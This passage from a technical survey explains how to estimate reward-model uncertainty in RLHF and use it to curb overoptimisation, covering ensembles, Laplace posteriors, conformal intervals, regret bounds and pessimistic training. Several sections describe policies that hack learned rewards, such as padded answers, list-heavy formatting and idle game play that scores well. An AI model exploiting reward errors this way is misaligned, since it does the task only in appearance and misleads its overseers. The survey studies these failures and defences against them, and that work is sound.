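| Annotators split evenly | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Nobody has compared the pair | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

One more label would leave the first prediction at 50% but move the second to 91% or 9%. Some developers measure uncertainty by the gap between two scores, but the gap is zero in both cases, so it cannot show where a new label would help.

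### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. Its members may differ in their random seeds, the sample of comparisons they train on, or the pretrained language model they start from. To score a response, the developer runs every member and takes the mean score as R̂ and the standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty. Some versions save compute by sharing one frozen language model and training only several small output networks, or several sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the model's weights. Dropout needs only one trained model, which scores the response repeatedly with different random units switched off each time.

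Comparisons don't determine the constant added to each member's scores, and differences in this constant can inflate the spread. If one member scores responses A and B at 1 and 2, and another scores them at 6 and 7, the standard deviation for each response is 3.5, although both members prefer B by exactly 1. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that centres each member's scores around zero.

Small ensembles also estimate the spread poorly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K−1)), which is 71% for five members and 32% for twenty. The formula assumes that members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, but members that share data or pretraining are not independent.

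Agreement between ensemble members cannot rule out a bias that all annotators share, because every member learns it. Members can also share errors if they use the same frozen language model. If that model produces the same activations for a valid proof and a fabricated one, each member's output network gives both proofs the same score. Using differently pretrained models can remove some of these shared errors, but not those in the labels.

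### The curvature around one fitted model

The Laplace approximation starts from a single fitted model instead. If many nearby weight vectors explain the comparisons almost as well as the best one, the weights are uncertain, and the curvature of the loss measures this. The method needs the fitted weights θ̂, the comparisons and a prior, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. It approximates the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data, by a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, where

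H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)·zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI.

Here zᵢ is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the observed choice, and λ is the strength of the prior. For a response with features φ, the score has mean θ̂·φ and standard deviation √(φᵀH⁻¹φ).

If the prior is weak and response A beats response B in 73 of 100 comparisons, H is about 100 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 19.7. The standard deviation is 1/√19.7, or 0.23, which matches the standard error given earlier for the same data. If A wins all 100 comparisons, the prior largely determines the result. With λ = 1 the estimated difference is 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and with λ = 0.01 it is 7.2 with a standard deviation of 3.5.

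Developers usually apply the method to the last layer alone because H for a whole language model is too large. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to LoRA adapters, so the uncertainty also covers some of the weights that compute the features.

Dropping the factors pᵢ(1−pᵢ) gives the linear confidence width,

‖φ‖ in the norm of V⁻¹ = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), with V = Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI.

Suppose the two responses differ only by one unit of politeness in 990 comparisons, and only by one invented quotation in another 10. With λ = 1, V is diagonal, with entries 991 for politeness and 11 for invented quotations.

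| Difference between two new responses | Width |
|---|---|
| One unit of politeness | 0.032 |
| One invented quotation | 0.30 |
| Ten invented quotations | 3.0 |

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in an estimated reward difference is at most this width times the length of θ̂ − θ* in the norm of V. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues bounds that length. The same calculation works for whole policies, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) measures the width between two policies from the difference in their expected features.

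The simplified width treats all comparisons as equally informative. If every pair differs in reward by 5, p(1−p) is 0.0066. With a weak prior, the width is then about 12 times smaller than the Laplace standard deviation.

Both measures also assume that the model's form is right. In the earlier example, answers improve up to 500 words and then get worse, but R̂ is linear in length. Suppose the developer fits R̂ to 10,000 comparisons of answers with lengths spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, and the fitted R̂ rises by 1 per 100 words. It scores an 800-word answer 6 higher than a 200-word one, and the Laplace standard deviation of that difference is only 0.18. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but far too slowly, because the calculation excludes the possibility that reward isn't linear in length.

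### Predicting the noise in the labels

A reward model can also output a normal distribution of rewards for each response, given by a mean and a variance. To predict which of two responses a person will choose, the model averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both distributions. If the means differ by 2 and both variances are zero, the model predicts that the response with the higher mean will be chosen 88% of the time. If the variances add up to 9 instead, the prediction falls to 72%. Training adjusts the means and variances to fit the observed choices.

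This variance is aleatoric, so it doesn't shrink as data accumulates, and a small value doesn't show that the model has seen enough data. A large value can indicate that annotators disagree about a response. But a single pair of responses isn't enough to determine the variance, because a reward difference of 0.94 with no variance also gives a win rate of 72%. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparisons with other responses and a correct assumption about the shape of the noise.

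In an ensemble of reward models that each output a mean and a variance, the average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that earlier work of this kind improved benchmark accuracy. The paper's own model treats the reward as a random variable and updates the reward's distribution using a few examples supplied with the prompt.

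### The RewardUQ comparison

Most studies of uncertain rewards adopt one method and test only its effect on later training. *RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compares the uncertainty estimates themselves. It tests four methods:

| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 LoRA adapters |
| Dropout | 20 random masks applied to a policy trained with DPO |
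| Bayesian linear head | Simplified Laplace posterior over the last layer |

The starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork models with up to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods ran only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. Training used UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) or the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000), and testing used RewardBench.

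Each method gives a response an interval of R̂ plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With T right and F wrong predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the main score is

C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly. If it is confident about every pair, it scores 0.40. If it is confident about only 500 of its right answers and 40 of its wrong ones, it scores 0.48.

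*RewardUQ* also measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies (the calibration error), and how far those frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The size and type of the starting model mattered most. Both methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when it had already been trained as a reward model. The adapter and dropout methods did better when they started from a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The advantage of the Skywork models may come from their 26 million extra comparisons as well as from a better basis for measuring uncertainty.

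The calibration error was typically below 0.10, and the error of the bounds was typically below 0.04. The bounds' error was below 0.01 for the two models examined most closely, which had 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. One exception was the ensemble of heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, where it rose sharply.

A reward model can have a low calibration error without giving useful uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* counts every test pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero. Bounds of 0% and 100% also give zero error. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, so their low errors are only modest evidence of useful uncertainty.

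Separate intervals for two responses can also overlap even when the difference between their rewards is well determined. In the example with two features, suppose both responses contain one invented quotation and one response is a unit more polite than the other. The widths of their separate intervals add up to 0.61, almost entirely because of the quotation they share, but the width for the difference is only 0.032.

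The study did not train policies, so it doesn't show which estimates remain useful once optimisation starts to seek out errors.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the reward model with a test on held-out data. The simplest version needs a fitted R̂ and n new responses with numerical ratings. The developer computes the absolute error of R̂ on each, sorts the errors and takes the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the acceptable failure rate. If this error is q, the interval for a new response is R̂ ± q. With 99 ratings and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee is

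P(the new rating lies in its interval) ≥ 1 − α.

*PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, explains that this guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration data and the new response would be equally probable in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument holds even for a very inaccurate reward model, but its intervals are very wide.

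The guarantee applies to ratings rather than the intended reward, so an interval can reliably contain a biased rating. It also holds only on average over responses, so intervals with 90% coverage could miss the rating every time on the rarest tenth of questions.

When the policy changes, new responses are no longer exchangeable with the calibration responses. Suppose the intervals always miss the ratings of one kind of response, and that kind grows from 0.1% of responses under the base policy to 10% under the new one. Misses of this kind then rise from 0.1% to 10% of all cases. If the ratings of each response keep the same distribution, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new policies. That distance is about 0.1 in this example, so a 90% coverage guarantee drops to about 80%.

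Weighted conformal prediction corrects for the shift by weighting each calibration error by the ratio of the response's density under the current policy to its density under the base policy. The new response also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. In the example, a response of the rare kind has a weight of 100. If none of the 99 calibration responses is of that kind, the new response carries 53% of the total weight, so the 90% interval is infinitely wide. Making it finite takes roughly 900 calibration responses.

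*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says the main practical obstacle is that such ratios are hard to compute. They are easier to compute for language models, which give the probability of any text they generate, but the ratios for long responses can be so extreme that almost every interval is infinite. Weights that do not depend on the data avoid this problem but lose the 1 − α guarantee under a shift, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

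Optimisation also complicates the guarantee, because it makes the policy's responses depend on the data used to fit R̂. Protein designers face the same problem when they use a fitted model to propose new molecules. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the guarantee to one round of this design, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers agents that repeatedly choose new data. The resulting intervals depend on how the designer searched, whereas a Bayesian posterior, as *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) notes, is the same for a molecule found by chance as for one that an optimiser selected for its high score.

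Developers can instead recalibrate on responses from the current policy. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) do this during training in *C-GRPO* to decide how many answers to sample per question. They can check each answer against a known solution or with unit tests, whereas developers who rely on human ratings would need new labels for each recalibration.

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) avoids new labels by reducing each response to a few features of an AI judge's assessment. A classifier learns to tell the current policy's features from the original ones, and its output gives the density ratios. The method assumes that a given assessment remains equally reliable as the policy changes. Reward hacking violates this assumption because the policy learns to produce bad answers that get good assessments.

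### Intervals that vary between responses

An interval of R̂ ± q has the same width for every response, so it cannot show which scores to distrust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the width vary. Its model, UARM, predicts quantiles of the rating. For example, 11 quantiles divide the possible ratings into ten pieces, each of which should contain the actual rating 10% of the time. For each calibration response, the method finds the smallest number k for which the narrowest run of k adjacent pieces contains the actual rating. It then applies the conformal rule to these numbers. If the rule gives nine, the interval for a new response is its narrowest run of nine pieces.

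Average coverage again requires exchangeability. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches the target for almost every individual response, but the proof assumes independent samples from one distribution, quantile estimates that converge to the true quantiles, and ratings whose distribution has a single peak.

The tests of UARM used three datasets, with a fifth of each training set reserved for calibration and α = 0.1. Each method predicted the ratings and ranked the test responses by uncertainty. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, for the half of the test responses to which each method gave the lowest uncertainty.

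| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three. But these figures depend on both prediction accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty ranking, and each method is tested on a different half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropout had a lower R² than the deep ensemble (0.863) but also a lower squared error (0.073 against 0.110), which is possible only because the ratings in its half varied less. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the rating. They mention less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments only test predictions, and they leave policy training to future work.

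The interval's width also mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. With unlimited data, the quantiles converge to the actual spread of ratings for each response. For an unfamiliar response, they are extrapolations, and nothing forces the interval to widen. Lee, Noh and colleagues add that UARM's calibration does not correct for a change in the policy. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which puts conformal intervals around AI judges' scores, also leaves distribution shift an open problem.

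### From a posterior to a bound on regret

A posterior over whole reward functions gives a bound on a policy's regret. Error bars on individual scores do not directly give one, because regret depends on everything the policy does and on the best alternative. To compute the bound, the developer draws many reward functions from the posterior, computes the policy's regret under each and takes a high quantile of the results. Suppose a policy always gives response A, and the only alternative is B. If the posterior for B's reward minus A's is normal with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.3, B has a 25% chance of being better. The 95% quantile of the regret is −0.2 + 1.645 × 0.3, or 0.29.

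Brown and Niekum introduced this method for demonstrations in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They assumed a linear reward and an expert who chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. The same demonstrations can fit rewards of many scales, so they required the absolute values of the weights to sum to one. They also accounted for the finite number of draws. With 1,000 draws, the 961st smallest regret is a 95%-confidence upper bound on the 95% quantile of regret.

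In 200 random grid worlds, the bound averaged 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine, and it exceeded the true regret about 98% of the time. An older worst-case bound gave 143 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations, and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. In a driving simulator, the new bound ranked three policies correctly from one safe demonstration. A simpler bound based on how often each feature occurred ranked the safest policy last, below one that deliberately hit other cars.

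The bounds depended on how reliable the algorithm assumed the expert to be. When the expert acted at random 20% of the time but the algorithm assumed near-perfect choices, the bound often fell below the true regret. Drawing more samples from the posterior cannot correct this, because the assumed model of the expert is wrong.

Brown and Niekum's algorithm had to solve the task again for every candidate reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) removed this step by learning from comparisons of trajectories. Its method, Bayesian REX, freezes a network's features and samples only the weights of the last layer. A policy's expected return is then the dot product of those weights and the policy's expected features, so the features need to be estimated only once to evaluate the policy under every sampled reward. With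 66 comparisons, the method drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

They used the samples to compute a lower bound on a policy's return rather than an upper bound on its regret. The table gives results for two Atari games. The idle policies keep the game running without doing anything useful.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5% quantile | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
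| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy had a high mean because it collected a tiny predicted reward at each of about 100,000 steps. Its low quantile was poor because the small uncertainty at each step added up too. In Breakout, the low quantile was higher for the idle policy than for one that played very well. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so skilled play was as far from the reward model's training data as a new way of cheating would be. After Brown, Coleman and colleagues added one ranked trajectory from each of these two policies, the low quantile changed to 289 for the skilled policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

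Later work used such bounds to decide what data to collect. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses questions that should lower the regret quantile, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses that quantile to judge whether a robot has had enough demonstrations. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to language models, with a normal prior on the reward weights and the Bradley–Terry model for preferences. It takes a wide posterior to mean that many rewards fit the data, then tests the inferred reward by training with it.

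A regret bound for a language model would also require training the best possible policy for every sampled reward, which takes far too much compute. For a fixed list of candidate responses, the calculation takes little compute because the best candidate under each sampled reward is the one with the highest score. Such a bound covers only the responses on the list and holds only to the extent that the posterior is right.

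## Optimising a cautious estimate of the reward

If each score has an error bar, a developer can train the policy on a lower estimate of the reward, with the largest reductions where there is least data. This approach, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed dataset.

### Why a lower estimate helps

The central inequality bounds regret by two terms: how much R̂ underrates the best policy, and how much it overrates the policy that training picks. Suppose the error of R̂ on each response is at most a known width u(x,y), and the policy trains on R̂ − u. This estimate never exceeds R, so the overvaluation term cannot be positive. The estimate can fall below R by at most 2u, so

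regret ≤ 2·E_π*[ u(x,y) ].

The trained policy no longer appears on the right-hand side of the bound. Pessimism therefore requires accurate scores only for the best policy, π*, whereas plain maximisation of R̂ requires them for every policy the optimiser might choose. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of π*.

For example, response A scores 0.7 with a width of 0.05, and response B scores 0.9 with a width of 0.5. The lower estimates are 0.65 and 0.4, so a pessimistic policy picks A. It can do at most 0.1 worse than a policy that always gives the better-known response. But if both scores are correct, it loses 0.2 by not picking B, because a pessimistic policy passes over good responses when there is little evidence for them.

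If every response has the same uncertainty width, subtracting that width from the scores doesn't change their ranking. Pessimism therefore does nothing about the winner's curse when selecting the highest of 1,000 equally noisy scores.

### A confidence set for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for linear rewards. It first fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood and collects every weight vector within distance f of θ̂, where f is the error bound from their Lemma 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, this confidence set contains the intended weights θ*. For each policy, the algorithm finds the weights in the set that give that policy the lowest average reward. It returns the policy whose worst-case average reward is highest.

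Let φ̄_π be the average feature vector of a policy's responses, and v a fixed reference vector. Ignoring the limit on the length of θ, the worst case is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄_π − v) − f·‖φ̄_π − v‖, in the norm of (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹.

The penalty is largest for policies whose features differ from v in directions that the comparisons rarely tested. Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the returned policy is at most

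C·√( (d + log(1/δ))/(κ²M) + λB² ) · ‖φ̄_π* − v‖, in the same norm.

The square root is the estimation error, and the last factor measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy.

The four-action problem in which maximum likelihood fails shows the effect. With M = 10,000, only one comparison links a₁ and a₂ to the other actions, and it may favour the worse action. The table uses the resulting estimates, with f = 0.05 and the features of a₃ as the reference.

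| Action | Intended reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | −1 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Plain maximisation picks a₁, while pessimism picks a₄, the best action. As M grows, f and the penalty on a₄ both shrink as 1/√M. The penalties on a₁ and a₂ stay near 5 because their scores still depend on only one comparison.

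Theorem 3.10 gives a matching lower bound. It covers problems where the coverage factor, with v = 0 and λ = 0, is at most Λ. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and M is at least of order dΛ², then for some choice of features, every method has a problem in this family where its regret is at least of order

Λ·√(d/M).

Therefore, no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor when the range of rewards is fixed. The upper bound also contains 1/κ, which grows with that range and does not appear in the lower bound.

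The reference vector v is needed because comparisons only provide information about differences between responses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, action a₀ has features (1, 1) and a₁ has features (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so the data contain no information about its weight. With v = 0 and λ = 0.0001, the coverage factor for a₀ is about 100, although the uncertain weight affects both actions equally. Setting v to the features of a₁ reduces the factor to about 1.

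Subtracting v does not change which action maximises R̂, but it can change the pessimistic choice. If a₁ is the reference, it has no penalty and acts as the default, so the policy switches to a₀ only if a₀'s estimated advantage exceeds about f. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and see penalties for leaving the base policy as a substitute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stays closer to the original formula. It penalises a response's hidden state in the directions where the initial fine-tuned model's responses vary little, and links this penalty to a practical regulariser. Its measure of coverage comes from that model's responses, so the reward estimate for a familiar kind of response can count as certain even if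 annotators have rarely compared such responses with others.

### From several scores to one

Developers who use an ensemble of reward models have to combine several scores into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three rules for doing this: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean is not pessimistic, since one model's extremely high score can still raise it.

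Hahami and colleagues derive such rules from a probability distribution over each response's reward. They ask which single number should replace R̂ in the usual objective with a KL penalty of weight β, and get two answers.

One derivation averages over the uncertainty. It treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a response with reward r is optimal, averages this over the possible rewards, and converts the result back into a reward:

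β·log E[ exp(r/β) ].

The other derivation, distributionally robust optimisation, imagines an adversary who replaces the reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays β·KL(Q‖p) for doing so. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

−β·log E[ exp(−r/β) ].

If the reward is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by σ²/β. The penalty for this shift is σ²/(2β), leaving a net value of μ − σ²/(2β). Averaging gives μ + σ²/(2β). The table compares the two values at β = 0.1.

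| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Averaging | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Robust | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Suppose the base policy gives both responses equally often. The optimal policy then gives B 2.7 times as often as A when it uses the means, and 148 times as often when it uses the averaging formula. With the robust score, it gives A 20 times as often as B. Uncertainty raises a response's score under averaging because the exponential in the formula gives most weight to the chance that the response is excellent, and it lowers the robust score because the adversary gives most weight to the chance that the response is terrible.

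A developer who fully trusts the distribution should use μ without either correction, because the expected value of the penalised objective depends only on the mean reward. Caution is useful when μ is a noisy estimate. In an earlier example, one response in a thousand was of an unfamiliar kind. These responses were worth −1, and the noise in their scores had a standard deviation of 3. At β = 0.5, the policy produced almost only unfamiliar responses. Subtracting σ²/(2β), which is 9, from their scores exactly cancels the average effect of the noise on the policy's weights, and the intended reward rises from about −1 to about 2.

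This correction has the same form as the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Hahami and colleagues present 1/(2β) as a principled default, but it depends on using the same β for the policy's KL penalty and for the adversary. They note that the two values of β need not be equal.

The robust formula also connects the other two rules, approaching the mean as β grows and the ensemble's minimum as β approaches zero. If four members of an ensemble score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at −1, the formula gives a value near 0.6 when β is large and near −1 when β is close to zero.

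| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exact robust score | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 0.28 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives an estimate below the lowest score from any ensemble member, because the five members' scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate skewness and other finer features of the distribution.

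### Training policies with ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. They adapted the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. One version of the dataset had clean labels, and another had 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among annotators.

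In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over that of the average single model by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule.

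Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On each task, all 25 reward models of a given size had similar held-out accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers.

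For best-of-n on summaries, the largest models gave these win rates over the base policy, with a larger reward model as judge:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Both ensembles in the table used the mean. The cautious rules generally did no better than the mean, and the minimum did worse overall, which suggests that most of the gain came from combining varied models rather than from caution. The judge was trained on the same preference data as these models, so it may share their errors. A separate language model acting as judge found more reward hacking.

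Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults that every member shared. When they trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble prevented none of this, because all its members scored these changes as improvements.

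Shared errors limit how much an ensemble can help. If the errors of K members have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1−ρ)/K times that of one member. At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and an ensemble of any size reduces it by less than 50%. The spread between members reflects only the errors they do not share, so subtracting it from their average cannot correct the shared errors. The random label noise in Coste and colleagues' experiment may have favoured ensembles, because such noise adds no systematic bias for the members to share.

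*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that the gold reward would produce, provided the members are unbiased. If they share a bias, it converges to the policy that their biased average would produce.

The most varied ensembles also need the most compute, since each member requires its own pretraining run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model. This countered the fall in gold score seen with a single head and added little compute, but because the heads share one network, they all miss whatever that network fails to represent.

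More recent methods estimate uncertainty in other ways. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ensembles or prompts a language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) selects the best-of-n response using a lower estimate of the reward, R̂ − λα, where α is an uncertainty score. Its argument requires α to be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, so an excellent but unusual response receives the same penalty as an exploit.

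Pan and colleagues propose shrinking a response's influence on training instead of lowering its score. Their method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. They multiply the difference by

(signal variance) / (signal variance + noise variance of this response),

so a response with a very wide interval has almost no effect. In their example, a padded answer scores 20 and a good, brief one scores 8, in a group of four with an average of 9. Ordinary GRPO strongly reinforces the padded answer and slightly discourages the good one. The new weight fixes only the first problem. The formula still uses the unweighted average, so the good answer remains below it. Lowering the padded answer's score to 5 would bring the average down to 5.25 and put the good answer above it.

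### The chi-squared penalty as pessimism

Huang and colleagues obtain pessimism without an ensemble, by penalising the chi-squared divergence. Let C(π) = 1 + χ²(π‖π0), and let ε be the root-mean-square error of R̂ on the base policy's responses. The average error under any policy π is at most ε·√C(π), which in turn is at most βC(π)/2 + ε²/(2β) for any positive β. Therefore

J(π,R) ≥ J(π,R̂) − (β/2)·C(π) − ε²/(2β).

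The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the first two maximises a lower estimate of the intended return. With β = ε/√C(π*), the regret is at most 2ε√C(π*). This bound depends on how well the base policy covers the best policy, not on which policies the optimiser might reach.

In the example with 1,000 responses, ε is 0.032, and C is 10.1 for a policy that spreads its probability over the 99 good responses, so β should be about 0.01. The resulting policy gives the worthless response 2% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.88. Its regret is 0.02, well below the guaranteed bound of 0.20, whereas plain maximisation has a regret of 0.9.

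Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y|x)/π0(y|x) as the implied reward, the new version uses

β·( z + log z ),

and clips extreme differences between two responses. The z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues keep because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to zero, and the DPO derivation does not allow that. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a response can become at most about 1 + R_max/β times as likely as before, up to a constant. Under a KL penalty alone the limit is about exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and 22,000.

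With M comparisons and a well-chosen β, the regret is at most of order

V·exp(2R_max)·√( C(π*)·log(N/δ)/M ),

where N is the number of policies in the class and V limits the implied reward differences. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem where every β makes DPO either overoptimise or stay too close to the base policy.

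The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimum of the penalised objective. The best β depends on C(π*), which is unknown, and choosing β without it replaces √C(π*) with C(π*) in the bound. Because of the exponential factor, the theorem is more useful for understanding which policies need coverage than for estimating how many labels a chatbot needs. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences do not follow any reward function, no algorithm can succeed with coverage of only a single good policy.

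### Pessimism without training

The same penalty can replace best-of-n when a system chooses among sampled responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as under the base policy, so its average reward error is at most √n·ε. This limit loosens as n grows, while a small n may miss the best responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* bounds the regret by a sum of two terms, of order

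R_max·C(π*)·log(R_max/ε)/n + √n·ε.

Even with the best choice of n, the bound is of order ε^(2/3) for fixed coverage, and the paper proves that best-of-n cannot do better in general. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.01 at ε = 0.001, while a bound of order ε would be 0.001.

Best-of-n does better if the policy it has to match is not much more likely than the base policy to produce any particular good response. The recommended n is then about the largest density ratio between the two policies times log(R_max/ε). In the 1,000-response example, this gives an n of about 35, close to the n of 37 at which the intended reward peaks at 0.86.

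The paper's alternative, inference-time pessimism, sets the amount of caution separately from the amount of sampling. It draws N responses and uses their scores to find a threshold t such that the average of max(0, (R̂ − t)/β) equals one. It then draws fresh responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to that quantity, capped at one, and returns the first one accepted.

With β = 0.01 in the example, t is about 0.80. The method always accepts the worthless response, accepts each good response about half the time and never accepts a mediocre one. It needs about 20 fresh draws on average to accept one. The worthless response makes up 2% of accepted responses however many draws are available, while best-of-n returns it 63% of the time at n = 1,000.

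With a suitable β and enough samples, the regret is of order ε·√C(π*), which matches the lower bound for all methods of this kind. Drawing more samples can lower performance, but not below this guarantee. The required number of samples N is of order R_max·√C(π*)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, with the other factors equal to one, that is about 100 samples, compared with about 22 for the weaker guarantee of best-of-n.

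The paper tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several base policies and an open reward model. As n increased, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while its learned reward kept rising. With inference-time pessimism, the learned reward levelled off and accuracy did not fall, though the quality of the results still depended on the choice of β.

### Collecting labels where uncertainty is high

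Pessimism avoids responses that the data cover poorly. Developers can instead collect labels for them. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair of responses whose feature difference has the largest width,

‖φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₀)‖, in the norm of (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹.

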